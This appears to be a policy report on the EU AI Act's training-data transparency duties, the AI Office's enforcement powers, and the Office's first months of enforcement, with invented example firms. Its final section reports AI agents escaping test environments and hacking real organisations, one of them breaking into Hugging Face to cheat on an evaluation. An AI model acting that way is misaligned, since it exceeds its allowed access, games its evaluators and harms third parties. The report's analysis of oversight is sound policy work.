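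The final Model Documentation Form has no field for the share of data from each source. Its question about unsuitable sources is general, and its examples are all of unlawful material. Under the December draft, Fernhill would have had to tell the AI Office that synthetic text made up about 14% of its data and describe any filter it used for hazardous biology. It can leave both out of the final form.

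An industry paper on the March draft, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, had pressed for part of this. It argued that requiring companies to describe how they deal with harmful content goes beyond the AI Act, which mentions only the "unsuitability" of data sources, and it proposed a narrower duty for clear cases such as child sexual abuse material. It also proposed that companies report the amount of data in ranges and keep their methods for generating synthetic data to themselves, but the AI Office can still request the amount to two significant figures and a description of the methods.

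### The template

The AI Office previewed the template on 17 January 2025. Slaughter and May reported that providers would have to state the volume of each type of data, break it down by content (such as fiction, science or news) and list the top 10% of crawled domains for each type. Small firms would have had a lighter rule.

In the consultation that followed, rightsholders and civil society groups asked for complete lists of domains and datasets. According to COMMUNIA's *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), providers opposed naming any domains and wanted to decide for themselves which datasets counted as large. Neither side got its way. The final template kept the 10% list and the lighter rule for small firms, and it set the threshold for "large" at 3%. But it replaced volumes with very broad ranges, and the separate lists for each type of data with a single list compiled "in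 a representative manner".

Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation had published a blueprint for the template. Open Future says the blueprint influenced the template's list of legitimate interests, its coverage of every training stage and its categories of data sources. The blueprint also asked for exact figures on size and composition, much more information about licensed data, and technical detail on filtering, anonymisation and annotation. The Commission accepted general descriptions instead, and Open Future expects companies to answer with boilerplate about "state-of-the-art filtering".

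For crawled data, the blueprint proposed a weighted list of the top 5% of domains, or 100,000, for each type of data. Fernhill crawled 2 million domains for text, so its list would have had 100,000 domains under the blueprint and has 200,000 under the final template. The final template's list has no weights, so a reader cannot tell from it whether a chemistry archive supplied a thousand pages or several million.

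COMMUNIA suggests that the template held up better than the Code because the AI Office could decide what went into the template, whereas commitments in a voluntary code "can only go as far as the GPAI providers are willing to sign". Measures that companies found intolerable threatened the whole Code, which gave companies bargaining power that they lacked over the template.

Rightsholders were unhappy with the template. The European Federation of Journalists quotes a lawyer for German journalists who accused the Commission of having "caved in to the big tech companies". In 2026, members of the European Parliament asked for an itemised list of all copyrighted works used in training and for detailed crawling records, according to the Parliament's *Protecting copyrighted work and the EU's creative sector*. Scientific papers are copyrighted too, so such a list would reveal Fernhill's biology collection,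 which the current template does not.

### The arguments on each side

Companies argued most often that the duties went beyond the law. The paper on the December draft objected that the drafters had treated recitals, which only explain the Act, as enforceable articles. The objection was reasonable for some measures, since Article 53 requires a copyright policy but does not mention inspecting other people's datasets. It is weaker against the documentation form, because the Act itself requires information about how a provider obtained and selected its data.

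The same paper also warned of a "significant administrative burden" and argued that duplicative rules would divert resources from safety work. In 2023, *AI Act Under Threat from Pointless Copyright Demands*, from the tech industry association CCIA's Disruptive Competition Project, claimed that new copyright duties would harm European developers and were unnecessary because EU law already protected rightsholders. *A planned code of practice would reinforce the EU's artificial intelligence copyright* (2025), from the economics think tank Bruegel, took a similar view and found even the March draft "unnecessarily restrictive on copyright".

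The industry papers do not mention the fear of lawsuits directly. The closest they come is the complaint that checking datasets and proving lawful access would reverse the burden of proof, so that a company would have to show its innocence before anyone had accused it. The European Federation of Journalists said it hoped the summary would help rightsholders prove that developers had stolen their work. Companies therefore faced a real risk of being sued, but that is a weak reason for secrecy. A company that trained lawfully has less to fear from the summary, though it would still have to pay to defend itself against mistaken claims.

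A coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders replied to the March draft in STM's *Joint statement on the third draft*. It said that "reasonable efforts" could not satisfy a law that requires compliance, and that having no code would be better than this one. It warned that the disclosure duty would become meaningless if companies misused trade secret law to hide infringements. It also claimed that useful disclosure takes "little technical or financial effort". That is plausible for a list of domains, because a crawler has to record the sites it visits, but less so for old collections that a company has repeatedly merged, filtered and deduplicated.

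Researchers and open developers had different concerns. Hugging Face wanted the summary to give people with legitimate questions enough information to start their own investigations, which is less than they would need to prove infringement. Open Future argued that secrecy protects dominant companies. If so, weak disclosure hurts the smaller European developers that industry groups say they are defending. The Swiss developer of Apertus has shown that at least some small teams can publish a full list of pre-training datasets, although a research institute has fewer commercial secrets to protect than a company selling a frontier model.

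Supporters of data transparency did not always support stricter copyright rules. COMMUNIA, for example, supported more disclosure but opposed measures to stop models from producing text similar to protected works, because it feared these measures would restrict quotation, parody and other lawful uses.

### Which data are really trade secrets?

Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* called training data one of the industry's "most closely guarded secrets", but the EU's 2016 trade secrets directive protects information only if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The lobbying papers do not apply this test to the data fields one by one, so the ratings below are a rough judgement.

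| Information | Use to a competitor | Use to a rightsholder | Use to a safety regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of crawlers and how they treat opt-outs | almost none, since website owners can see them in their logs | high | low |
| Names of large public datasets | low, since anyone can download them | medium | medium |
| List of crawled domains | low, except for unusual sources | high | medium |
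| Names of licensors and data brokers | medium, since a rival could approach the same sellers | medium | medium |
| Share of each source at each stage of training | high | low | high |
| Filtering rules | high | low | high |
| Methods for generating synthetic data | high | low | high |

The trade secret argument is strong for the last three rows. Developers find a good data mixture through expensive experiments, and a rival who could read the result would save much of that money. The argument is weak for domain names, which providers tried hardest to keep out of the template. Competitors can crawl the same public web, and rightsholders would gain most from the list.

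The details that companies have the strongest case for keeping secret are thus largely the ones a safety regulator would want, while the public summary is better suited to showing what rightsholders want. This is a reason to give such details to officials, who must keep them confidential. Companies could still fear leaks, and the paper on the December draft also mentioned "information hazards", the danger that the details could help someone do harm. But neither concern explains why a regulator should not know what share of a model's data was synthetic.

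### Who signed

*Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (Euronews, 1 August 2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The European Commission's list had 21 full signatories in September 2026. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The other 14 are Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Almawave, AI Studio Delta and Open Hippo. Meta declined to sign, and DeepSeek is not on the list. xAI is listed separately because it signed only the safety and security chapter.

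Companies had practical reasons to sign the Code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The article also reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. This criticism came too late to explain why the wording of the Code and the template had become weaker, since both were already final, but it matters for enforcement. In July 2026, days before the Commission gained its power to fine providers, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that President Trump had accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price". He was reacting to an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, but officials considering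 a fine over a training summary would have to expect a similar reaction.

xAI's choice is awkward for the foothold argument, which assumes that data duties can open the way to safety oversight. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported the decision on 31 July 2025, and in the company's statement, which The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quotes, xAI said that it "supports AI safety". It has since sued California over that state's training data law. For this developer, at least, safety oversight was the easier thing to accept, and a regulator that began with data would have started where resistance was greatest.

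One company's signature is limited evidence, and other developers were less willing to accept safety oversight. The industry paper on the March draft also included requests to make outside safety assessments optional and to drop the reporting of near-misses. xAI still has data duties even though it refused two chapters of the Code. It must show its compliance by other means, so the AI Office may need to ask xAI more questions about its data than it asks a company that has filled in the Code's standard form.

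## What can the AI Office demand once a developer owes these duties?

A provider that breaches a data duty faces largely the same formal powers as one that breaches a safety duty. The AI Office can demand documents, examine the model and order corrections, and the Commission can impose fines. But officials must state a purpose whenever they request information or access, and checking a training summary is a poor reason for testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The legal claim in the foothold argument is therefore weak for frontier models, where the data duties add almost nothing to what the safety duties already allow. It is stronger for open-weight models below the systemic-risk threshold, whose developers have few other duties.

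According to Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it must entrust the work to the AI Office. A national regulator that suspects a problem with a summary cannot open its own case under these rules.

### Requests for information

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request a provider's documentation under Articles 53 and 55, and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess the provider's compliance with the Act. The second category matters more for training data, because the documentation only describes the data. Additional information could include a full list of crawled domains, a sample of a dataset or, in principle, the dataset itself. Article 91 does not exclude raw data, but the AI Office would have to show that it could not check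 compliance with less.

Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information the provider must supply, and the deadline. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before making a request. In its FAQ on the new powers, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues a "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

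Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled its first formal requests "Simple request for information". The term comes from EU competition law and also appears in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms. Under those laws, a company may leave a simple request unanswered but risks a fine if it gives a false answer. If the Commission wants to compel an answer, it adopts a formal decision.

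The AI Act does not make this distinction. The Commission's procedural rules for model enforcement, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), do not use the term either. Article 91 is ambiguous. A request need only mention fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, as a simple request would, but the provider "shall supply" what the Commission asks for. The Act's provision on fines removes most of the doubt, because it lists failure to comply with a request as a separate ground for a fine. A company that ignored a request because of the word "simple" would be taking a considerable risk, although it could argue that the title had misled it.

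### Access to the model

The European Commission's *Article 92* gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model, after it has consulted the AI Board, which represents the member states:

- to assess whether the provider complies with its obligations under the Act, if the information from Article 91 requests is insufficient;
- to investigate systemic risks of a model that the Act classifies as having systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel.

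The first ground covers every general-purpose model and every obligation, including the training summary and the copyright policy. The second covers only models with systemic risk, but the AI Office can rely on it without first finding the developer's documentation insufficient.

For either purpose, the Commission can request access through an API (an interface through which other software uses the model) or other technical means, "including source code". Under the procedural rules, this access can include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can match or exceed the access the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record the tests, so that the provider does not learn which dangerous questions the evaluators asked. The Commission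 can hire outside experts, but it must consider their contracts with this or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months, and the provider can object to the experts.

Article 92 does not clearly give the AI Office access to training data. It is a power to request access to a model, and the list of possible forms of access includes the model, its code and the machines it runs on, but not datasets. The list is not exhaustive, and at some companies an employee's level of access might extend to the data. Still, Article 91 is a better basis for requesting training data.

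### Corrective measures and fines

If the Commission finds a problem, it can request measures under the European Commission's *Article 93*. It can tell a provider to comply with Article 53, or with Article 54, which requires most providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. It can require a provider to take measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. It can also tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

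Article 93 slightly favours the data route. It lets the Commission demand compliance with Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55. The Commission can order a company to publish its training summary as soon as it finds the summary missing, but it must evaluate the model before ordering a company to reduce a systemic risk. It still does not need an evaluation to fine a company for breaching Article 55.

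The Commission could in theory withdraw a model from the market for lacking a training data summary, because Article 93 requires only that withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate". But a measure must also be proportionate, meaning that it goes no further than its aim requires, and withdrawal would be very hard to defend on that ground unless the provider had repeatedly refused to publish a summary.

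The procedural rules add an emergency power that could matter more. The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. It must also provisionally find that the provider has infringed the Act, but any infringement seems to be enough. A missing training summary could therefore allow the Commission to act against a dangerous model below the threshold, even if its provider had not broken any safety duty. A court might require the infringement to be related to the danger. A provider could also argue that the Commission cannot create this power in procedural rules, because the Act's articles on evaluations, measures and fines do not mention interim measures.

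The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a single maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to infringing the Act, ignoring a request for information, giving false or incomplete answers, failing to carry out a measure and refusing access to a model, so a provider cannot reduce its maximum fine by refusing to answer. Christoph gives the same figures for most breaches but, contrary to that text, a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for ignoring a request or refusing access. The lower figures probably come from Article 99, where they apply to misleading information given to national authorities and to bodies that certify AI systems.

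The Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach. The amount must reflect how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and the Commission must take account of commitments in the Code. Before deciding, it sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The Commission has five years from the end of the breach to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts this period, up to ten years in total. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

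Article 101 also mentions "periodic penalty payments", which would grow for as long as a company refused to comply, but it has no sentence giving the Commission the power to impose them. A very rich company could choose to pay one fine rather than hand over its training data.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

A case against a smaller model can start from a "qualified alert" as well as from the data duties. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can send the Office an alert under the European Commission's *Article 90* if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. Under Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an alert needs the votes of a simple majority of the panel's members.

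After an alert from the panel, the Commission can use its enforcement powers to assess the matter once it has informed the AI Board. Those powers seem to include evaluating a model below the threshold, but a provider could dispute this because the second ground in Article 92 covers only models with systemic risk. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information on its behalf.

An alert is a more natural start to a safety case than a defective summary because it concerns risk directly. But the panel has to support an alert with facts and reasons, and it may know very little about a model that few people have tested. A public training summary could supply some of those facts. For example, if a developer disclosed that it had trained on a large collection of virology data, the panel could cite this in an alert, even though the developer had fully complied with its data duties.

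### What officials must keep secret

*Article 78* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, request only data that is "strictly necessary", and secure it against attack. They can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement between the two sides protects it. This would let the AI Office exchange information with a foreign safety institute that has regulatory powers.

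Margoni and King (2026) point out that this protection has limits, because Article 78 refers to the exceptions in the EU's trade secrets directive, including those for the public interest. Calling a data mixture a trade secret mainly affects what the AI Office can tell others about it, and does not stop the Office from seeing it.

Officials must also delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. This is a problem for the institutional claim, because the AI Office cannot simply build a library of training data samples from its copyright cases and search it years later, when a model causes harm. It could keep what it had learned about requesting and reading data, but it would depend on the companies' own records for most of the underlying material.

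### Does a bad summary open the model?

A missing summary is a weak reason for examining a model. Article 92 allows a compliance evaluation only if the information from earlier requests is insufficient, and the AI Office can tell from a provider's website that the provider has published no summary. The AI Office can order publication, and the Commission can impose a fine, without anyone running the model.

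An implausible summary is a better reason to evaluate a model. Suppose a provider reports no synthetic data, but its model sometimes introduces itself as a rival company's assistant. That would suggest, though not prove, that the provider had trained it on the rival's output. If the AI Office asked about this, the provider denied it, and the documents didn't settle the question, testing the model could help, so the condition in Article 92 would be met. In its explanatory notice on the template, the European Commission claims "all enforcement powers under the AI Act" when it verifies a summary, and those powers must include evaluation.

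The scope of the tests would still depend on the stated purpose. The request must give reasons, and the procedural rules require access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". An evaluator looking for signs of a rival's output needs little more than the ability to ask the model many questions. An evaluator testing whether the model could help with a biological attack might need a version without its safety training, and checking the summary would not justify asking for that. EU courts can annul a decision for misuse of powers if an authority uses a power for a purpose other than its intended one, so a request for a biosecurity test presented as a check on a summary would clearly be open to challenge.

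In *Dow Benelux*, a 1989 competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could not use information from an inspection for a purpose other than the stated one, but could open a new inquiry to verify what it had happened to learn. If the same reasoning applies to the AI Act, evaluators who happened to find a dangerous capability while checking a summary could use the discovery as a reason for a separate case, though they would still need a legal ground for it.

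The explanatory notice limits the data route further. The AI Office will supervise summaries without a work-by-work assessment and without "checks whether specific content has been used or not" to train the model. This goes further than Recital 108, which rules out such an assessment for copyright compliance. Taken literally, the notice would prevent officials from checking whether the invented company Fernhill had left a biology collection out of its summary, even if their concern was unrelated to copyright. The notice cannot change the Act, but any provider under investigation would quote it. It does not affect questions under Article 55, so officials can ask about the same collection for safety reasons if Fernhill's model carries systemic risk.

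A case about data could lawfully become one about safety at two points. First, before requesting access to the model, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and its safeguards against systemic risk. Article 92 does not reserve this dialogue for evaluations that began as safety investigations. Second, if any evaluation under Article 92 raises a serious concern of systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk, whatever the reason for the evaluation. A thin training summary can lead to tests of the model only if it raises doubts that documents cannot resolve, and the tests would at first have to concern those doubts.

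### The direct route

Officials who are worried about a frontier model don't need any of this, because Article 55 already gives them enough basis to ask about its training data. The provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks "including their sources", and those risks include ones that stem from the model's development. If the answer is worrying, the AI Office can evaluate the model on the second ground in Article 92.

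Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories must give the AI Office some information before it asks for any. A signatory writes a framework that explains how it assesses systemic risks and which it would accept, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. It must also carry out a full risk assessment before releasing a model and report the results. The chapter treats training data as one source of evidence in that assessment. Its examples of ways to gather information about a risk include reviewing the data for signs of poisoning, the planting of material to change how the model behaves.

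Under Commitment 7 of the chapter, a signatory must send the AI Office a report on each model that describes at a high level how the company developed it, including the training method and data and how they differ from those of its other models. This comparison could be more useful to a safety regulator than a list of sources, because it would make a sudden shift towards, say, laboratory protocols easy to notice. The chapter also gives training data filtering as an example of a safety mitigation, and a signatory that relies on such a filter must describe it in the report.

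The direct route does not give a full account of the data either. A high-level description can be as vague as a public summary, and a company can gather evidence in ways other than reviewing its data. But the AI Office can follow up a vague answer with a request under Article 91 and state safety as the purpose.

### Where the data duties add reach

How much power the AI Office would lose without the data duties depends on the type of model:

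| Model | Other grounds for a formal case | What the data duties add |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk, closed or open-weight | Safety duties, documentation duties, direct investigation of systemic risk, alerts | Almost nothing |
| Below the threshold, closed | Documentation duties, alerts | Little, except a public text that outsiders can challenge |
| Below the threshold, open-weight | Alerts, doubts about the exemption or the classification | The main duties that a provider can breach |
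| Classification in dispute | Duty to notify the Commission, documentation duties unless the provider is exempt, alerts | Evidence about the amount of training data |

The provider of a closed model below the threshold (second row) still owes the AI Office technical documentation. If that documentation is poor, the AI Office can request more information and then evaluate the model for compliance. It would keep these powers even if legislators repealed the training summary and copyright policy requirements.

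The data duties matter most for open-weight models below the threshold, because their providers do not owe technical documentation. The AI Office can still ask such a provider to show that it qualifies for the exemption. Once the provider has shown this, officials can hold it to little beyond the training summary and the copyright policy.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets or will meet the threshold of 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's FAQ on provider obligations. The provider can contest the classification by arguing that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. If the Commission rejects the argument, the safety duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold only if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact match those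 of the most advanced models.

A provider that never notifies the Commission is harder to catch, because the public summary does not give the computing power used in training. For an open-weight model, however, the summary can help show that training passed the threshold. Anyone can count the parameters in the published weights, and the summary shows whether the training text exceeded 10 trillion (10^13) tokens. By the rule of thumb from the Fernhill example, a model trained on at least that many tokens passes the threshold if it has more than 10^25 ÷ (6 × 10^13) parameters, or about 167 billion.

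If the provider ran some of the text through the model more than once, the true figure is higher still. The estimate works less well for mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest open-weight models. Each token passes through only part of such a model, so the relevant number is the parameters active at one time, which can be a small fraction of the total. Even so, the calculation would give the AI Office a specific reason to ask why a company had not notified it, and a way to check the answer.

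### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026, days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. It delayed the main rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The law firm Wilson Sonsini confirms that it did not change when enforcement starts for general-purpose models. The Commission's online edition of the Act marks the passages that the Omnibus amended, and none of them are in Articles 53, 91, 92, 93 or 101, so the data duties and the powers to enforce them are unchanged.

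The Omnibus did widen the AI Office's responsibilities for AI systems, meaning the products that companies build on models. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office now exclusively supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot, and systems within very large online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including systems for law enforcement, border management and the courts. It also reports that the AI Office received new investigatory powers.

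The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if that result is foreseeable and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Its preamble lists "data cleaning" among the possible precautions. An official investigating an image generator under this ban would therefore have good reason to ask what the company removed from its training data, and would not need to base the request on the training summary.

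These changes make the data duties relatively less valuable for overseeing large companies that sell their own chatbots, because the AI Office has gained another direct way to investigate those companies. The changes matter much less for a developer that only publishes weights for others to build products with. The AI Office does not gain exclusive supervision of products that come from other companies and are not part of a very large platform or search engine. Christoph expected the additional responsibilities to worsen the AI Office's staff shortage.

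### A worked example

Suppose that Saltmarsh Labs, an invented company outside the EU with an annual turnover of €20 million, releases Saltmarsh-30B in October 2026. The model has 30 billion parameters, and Saltmarsh trained it on 8 trillion tokens. Training took about 1.4 × 10^24 operations by the usual estimate, enough for the model to count as general-purpose but well below the systemic-risk threshold. The weights are free to download under an open licence, so Saltmarsh owes no technical documentation and does not have to appoint a representative in the EU. It publishes no training summary.

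A German software firm that has built a product on the model wants to know whether the training data included conversations with users. It complains through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which covers breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The AI Office would probably write to Saltmarsh informally first.

If Saltmarsh does not reply, the AI Office can send a formal request, citing Article 53(1)(d) as its legal basis. The Office asks where the summary is, which data the company used, and how the company calculated the model's training computation. It needs the calculation to confirm that Saltmarsh is exempt from the documentation duties. It cannot demand the technical documentation, because Saltmarsh never had to write any. It also has no reason at this stage to ask about biological weapons.

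Saltmarsh will most likely fill in the template and publish it, and the case would end there. The AI Office would have gained a few pages of general information about the data. Whether that helps anyone judge the model's safety would depend on what Saltmarsh wrote in the fields about its sources.

If Saltmarsh still refuses, the Commission can order it to publish a summary and can begin proceedings to fine it. Three percent of its annual turnover is only €600,000, so the higher limit of €15 million applies, which is three-quarters of that turnover. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for small firms, but proportionality should keep the actual fine far below €15 million. The fine could be hard to collect because Saltmarsh has no staff or assets in the EU.

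In a third version, Saltmarsh publishes a summary that reports only public datasets of web pages and code, but independent researchers find that the model gives unusually detailed answers about modifying viruses. The AI Office asks which sources could explain this, and Saltmarsh replies that it doesn't know. The AI Office now arguably has insufficient information to judge whether the summary is complete, so it can open a compliance evaluation.

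The AI Office hardly needs the Commission's power to demand access, because it can download the weights and test the model itself. This makes the legal claim much less significant, since the data duties give the Office the most additional authority over exactly those models that it could already test without permission. The Office lacks information about the data and the code that Saltmarsh used to prepare them, and a request for information is more useful than an evaluation for getting it.

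A formal evaluation could still matter, because the Commission can require Saltmarsh to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Tests that officials ran informally on downloaded weights might not count. The defective summary would give officials a ground for a formal evaluation that the Act's safety duties do not provide for this model. An alert from the scientific panel could provide another ground, which would probably be easier to defend in court because the alert would concern the virus answers themselves.

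Suppose the Commission then orders Saltmarsh to withdraw the model. Saltmarsh takes the weights off its website, but anyone who downloaded them in October still has a copy. The order would stop the company from distributing the model further or releasing a new version without changes. It would have been more useful if the AI Office had known about the virus data before the release, but the template does not require the provider to publish anything until the model reaches the EU market.

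## What did the AI Office do with the duties once it could enforce them?

The AI Office gained enforcement powers in August 2026. In the first four months, to early December, it used the data duties mostly to pursue companies that had published no training summary or had ignored its informal questions about copyright. During the same period, it questioned developers of the most advanced models about safety, and then looked into incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, for example by running software) escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. Published accounts do not describe a case in which the data work and the safety work were connected by one leading to the other.

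### Compliance before enforcement

Providers of new models had been required to publish a summary since August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine them for failing to do so. Blankvoort and colleagues tried to find out how many had complied, using search engines and AI search tools and then checking model repositories, companies' legal pages and technical reports by hand. They began with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found no summary from any of them. In January 2026, Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv that they were still working to understand the requirements, and Mistral had not replied.

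The search could have missed a summary, because the Act does not require summaries to be published in one common place. But the researchers looked where an author or publisher would look, and a summary they could not find would not have been much use to anyone else.

They then turned to an index of open-source models, and by mid-January 2026 they had five documents to assess. Four were labeled public summaries. The fifth was a file in Microsoft's Phi-4 repository that followed roughly the same structure but didn't mention the AI Act.

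To grade them, the researchers wrote 242 checks, which they call metrics, each tied to one piece of information, such as the provider's name or contact details. An answer earned full marks, half marks or none, and important fields counted for more. Fields that did not apply to a model did not count toward its score. The transparency grade covers how clear, complete, consistent and correct the answers are, and the usefulness grade covers how easily a reader can access and understand them.

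| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) | Some irrelevant information |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) | Sends readers to outside papers for details of public datasets |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) | No contact details for the company itself, no version information |
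| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) | Details of synthetic data in the wrong field; hard to save a copy |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) | Sparse, with whole sections missing |

These grades reflect how well a developer filled in the form, not how much a reader learns about the model. Bria trained its model only on licensed data, for which the template requires very little, so it could earn an A for usefulness while disclosing almost nothing about its sources. The researchers also worked from the published documents, so a false answer in the right format could have scored well. One researcher did the scoring and another checked it with the first. They recorded no disagreements, but having two people score separately would have been a stronger test.

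Microsoft received a low grade for its Phi-4 summary, but it released the model in December 2024 and so did not owe a summary until August 2027. Still, the summary is a bad sign of what a large company might consider adequate. Where the form covers the use of public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

The researchers contacted four providers, but only the Apertus team had responded by the time of writing. It acknowledged the problems they had found and promised to take them into account in its next summary. Its summary for the later Apertus 1.5 still left out the crawled domains and other details, so even the developer with the best grade does not set a reliable standard.

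The study shows that a small team can fill in the template properly, which weakens any claim by a much larger company that the task is too difficult. But the developers that complied early were mostly small, already cared about openness, and had models far from the frontier. In January 2026, a safety regulator could learn nothing from the public summaries about the models it had most reason to worry about.

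It is unclear which large developers have published since. Euractiv reported in August that many developers had given only cursory information about their training data and some had given none, but it did not name them, and the Commission has not identified the companies it wrote to. Even fuller compliance might do little for accountability. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that disclosing what is in a dataset does not help much while the practices, standards and reasons behind it stay hidden.

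### The requests of 24 August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Two days later, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described them in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. By this account, there were two sets of requests.

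One set of requests went to developers of advanced models and concerned safety. The Commission asked how they use cybersecurity and the physical security of their buildings to protect their models from theft by people or by an AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said some providers did not receive this request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them for months.

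The other set, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training data template or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Euractiv added that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for not answering, much as in EU competition law.

Other accounts describe a single batch of requests. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (AFP, 2026) gave the same number and quoted a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying that the questionnaires mostly concerned safety and copyright. "More than 30" is the total for both subjects if these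 accounts are right, but the number for copyright alone if Euractiv is right.

The best evidence of overlap comes from Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers and who was therefore closer to the letters than most journalists. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. This suggests that the Office sent these providers the same general questions as other recipients, plus a safety supplement. Mätzler also infers from the requests that the Office expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk.

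The foothold argument would be stronger if a company that attracted attention by failing to publish a summary also had to explain how it had classified its model, because a data duty would then have produced information relevant to safety. But Mätzler was describing the Office's expectations, and the letters may not have included such a question. The Office could also ask about classification when supervising the other duties, without any copyright rule.

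Some developers probably received both sets of questions, but this is unproven. A frontier developer without a training summary would have met the criteria for both. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received any questions, but none replied immediately. None of these accounts identifies the officials who wrote the questions or read the answers, or describes an answer about copyright that prompted a question about safety.

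The Commission's later statements emphasised safety. On 9 October, Virkkunen told the AI Act's scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models. That description fits providers with safety duties much better than it fits companies that had not filled in the training data template. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, which Constantin quotes, she gave security, external evaluation and monitoring of use as examples of what the requests covered.

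### The inquiries into escaped agents

The most serious cases began with disclosures by the companies. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026), the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies had briefed the Commission by the following day, Foo (2026) reported for Reuters. The Commission did not yet have the power to compel them to do so.

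In early September, MLex (2026) reported another incident, in which OpenAI's models had targeted a German website. Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a test, after guessing login details that it treated as part of the exercise. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, added that the Commission had acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to submit a report required by the AI Act about an incident in May, when the company's models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

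The AI Office first relied on documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over voluntarily. It judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin, who cites a Euronews report. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. On 9 October it convened a special meeting of the scientific panel to discuss loss of control, whether humans can still monitor what models do, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's page on the panel.

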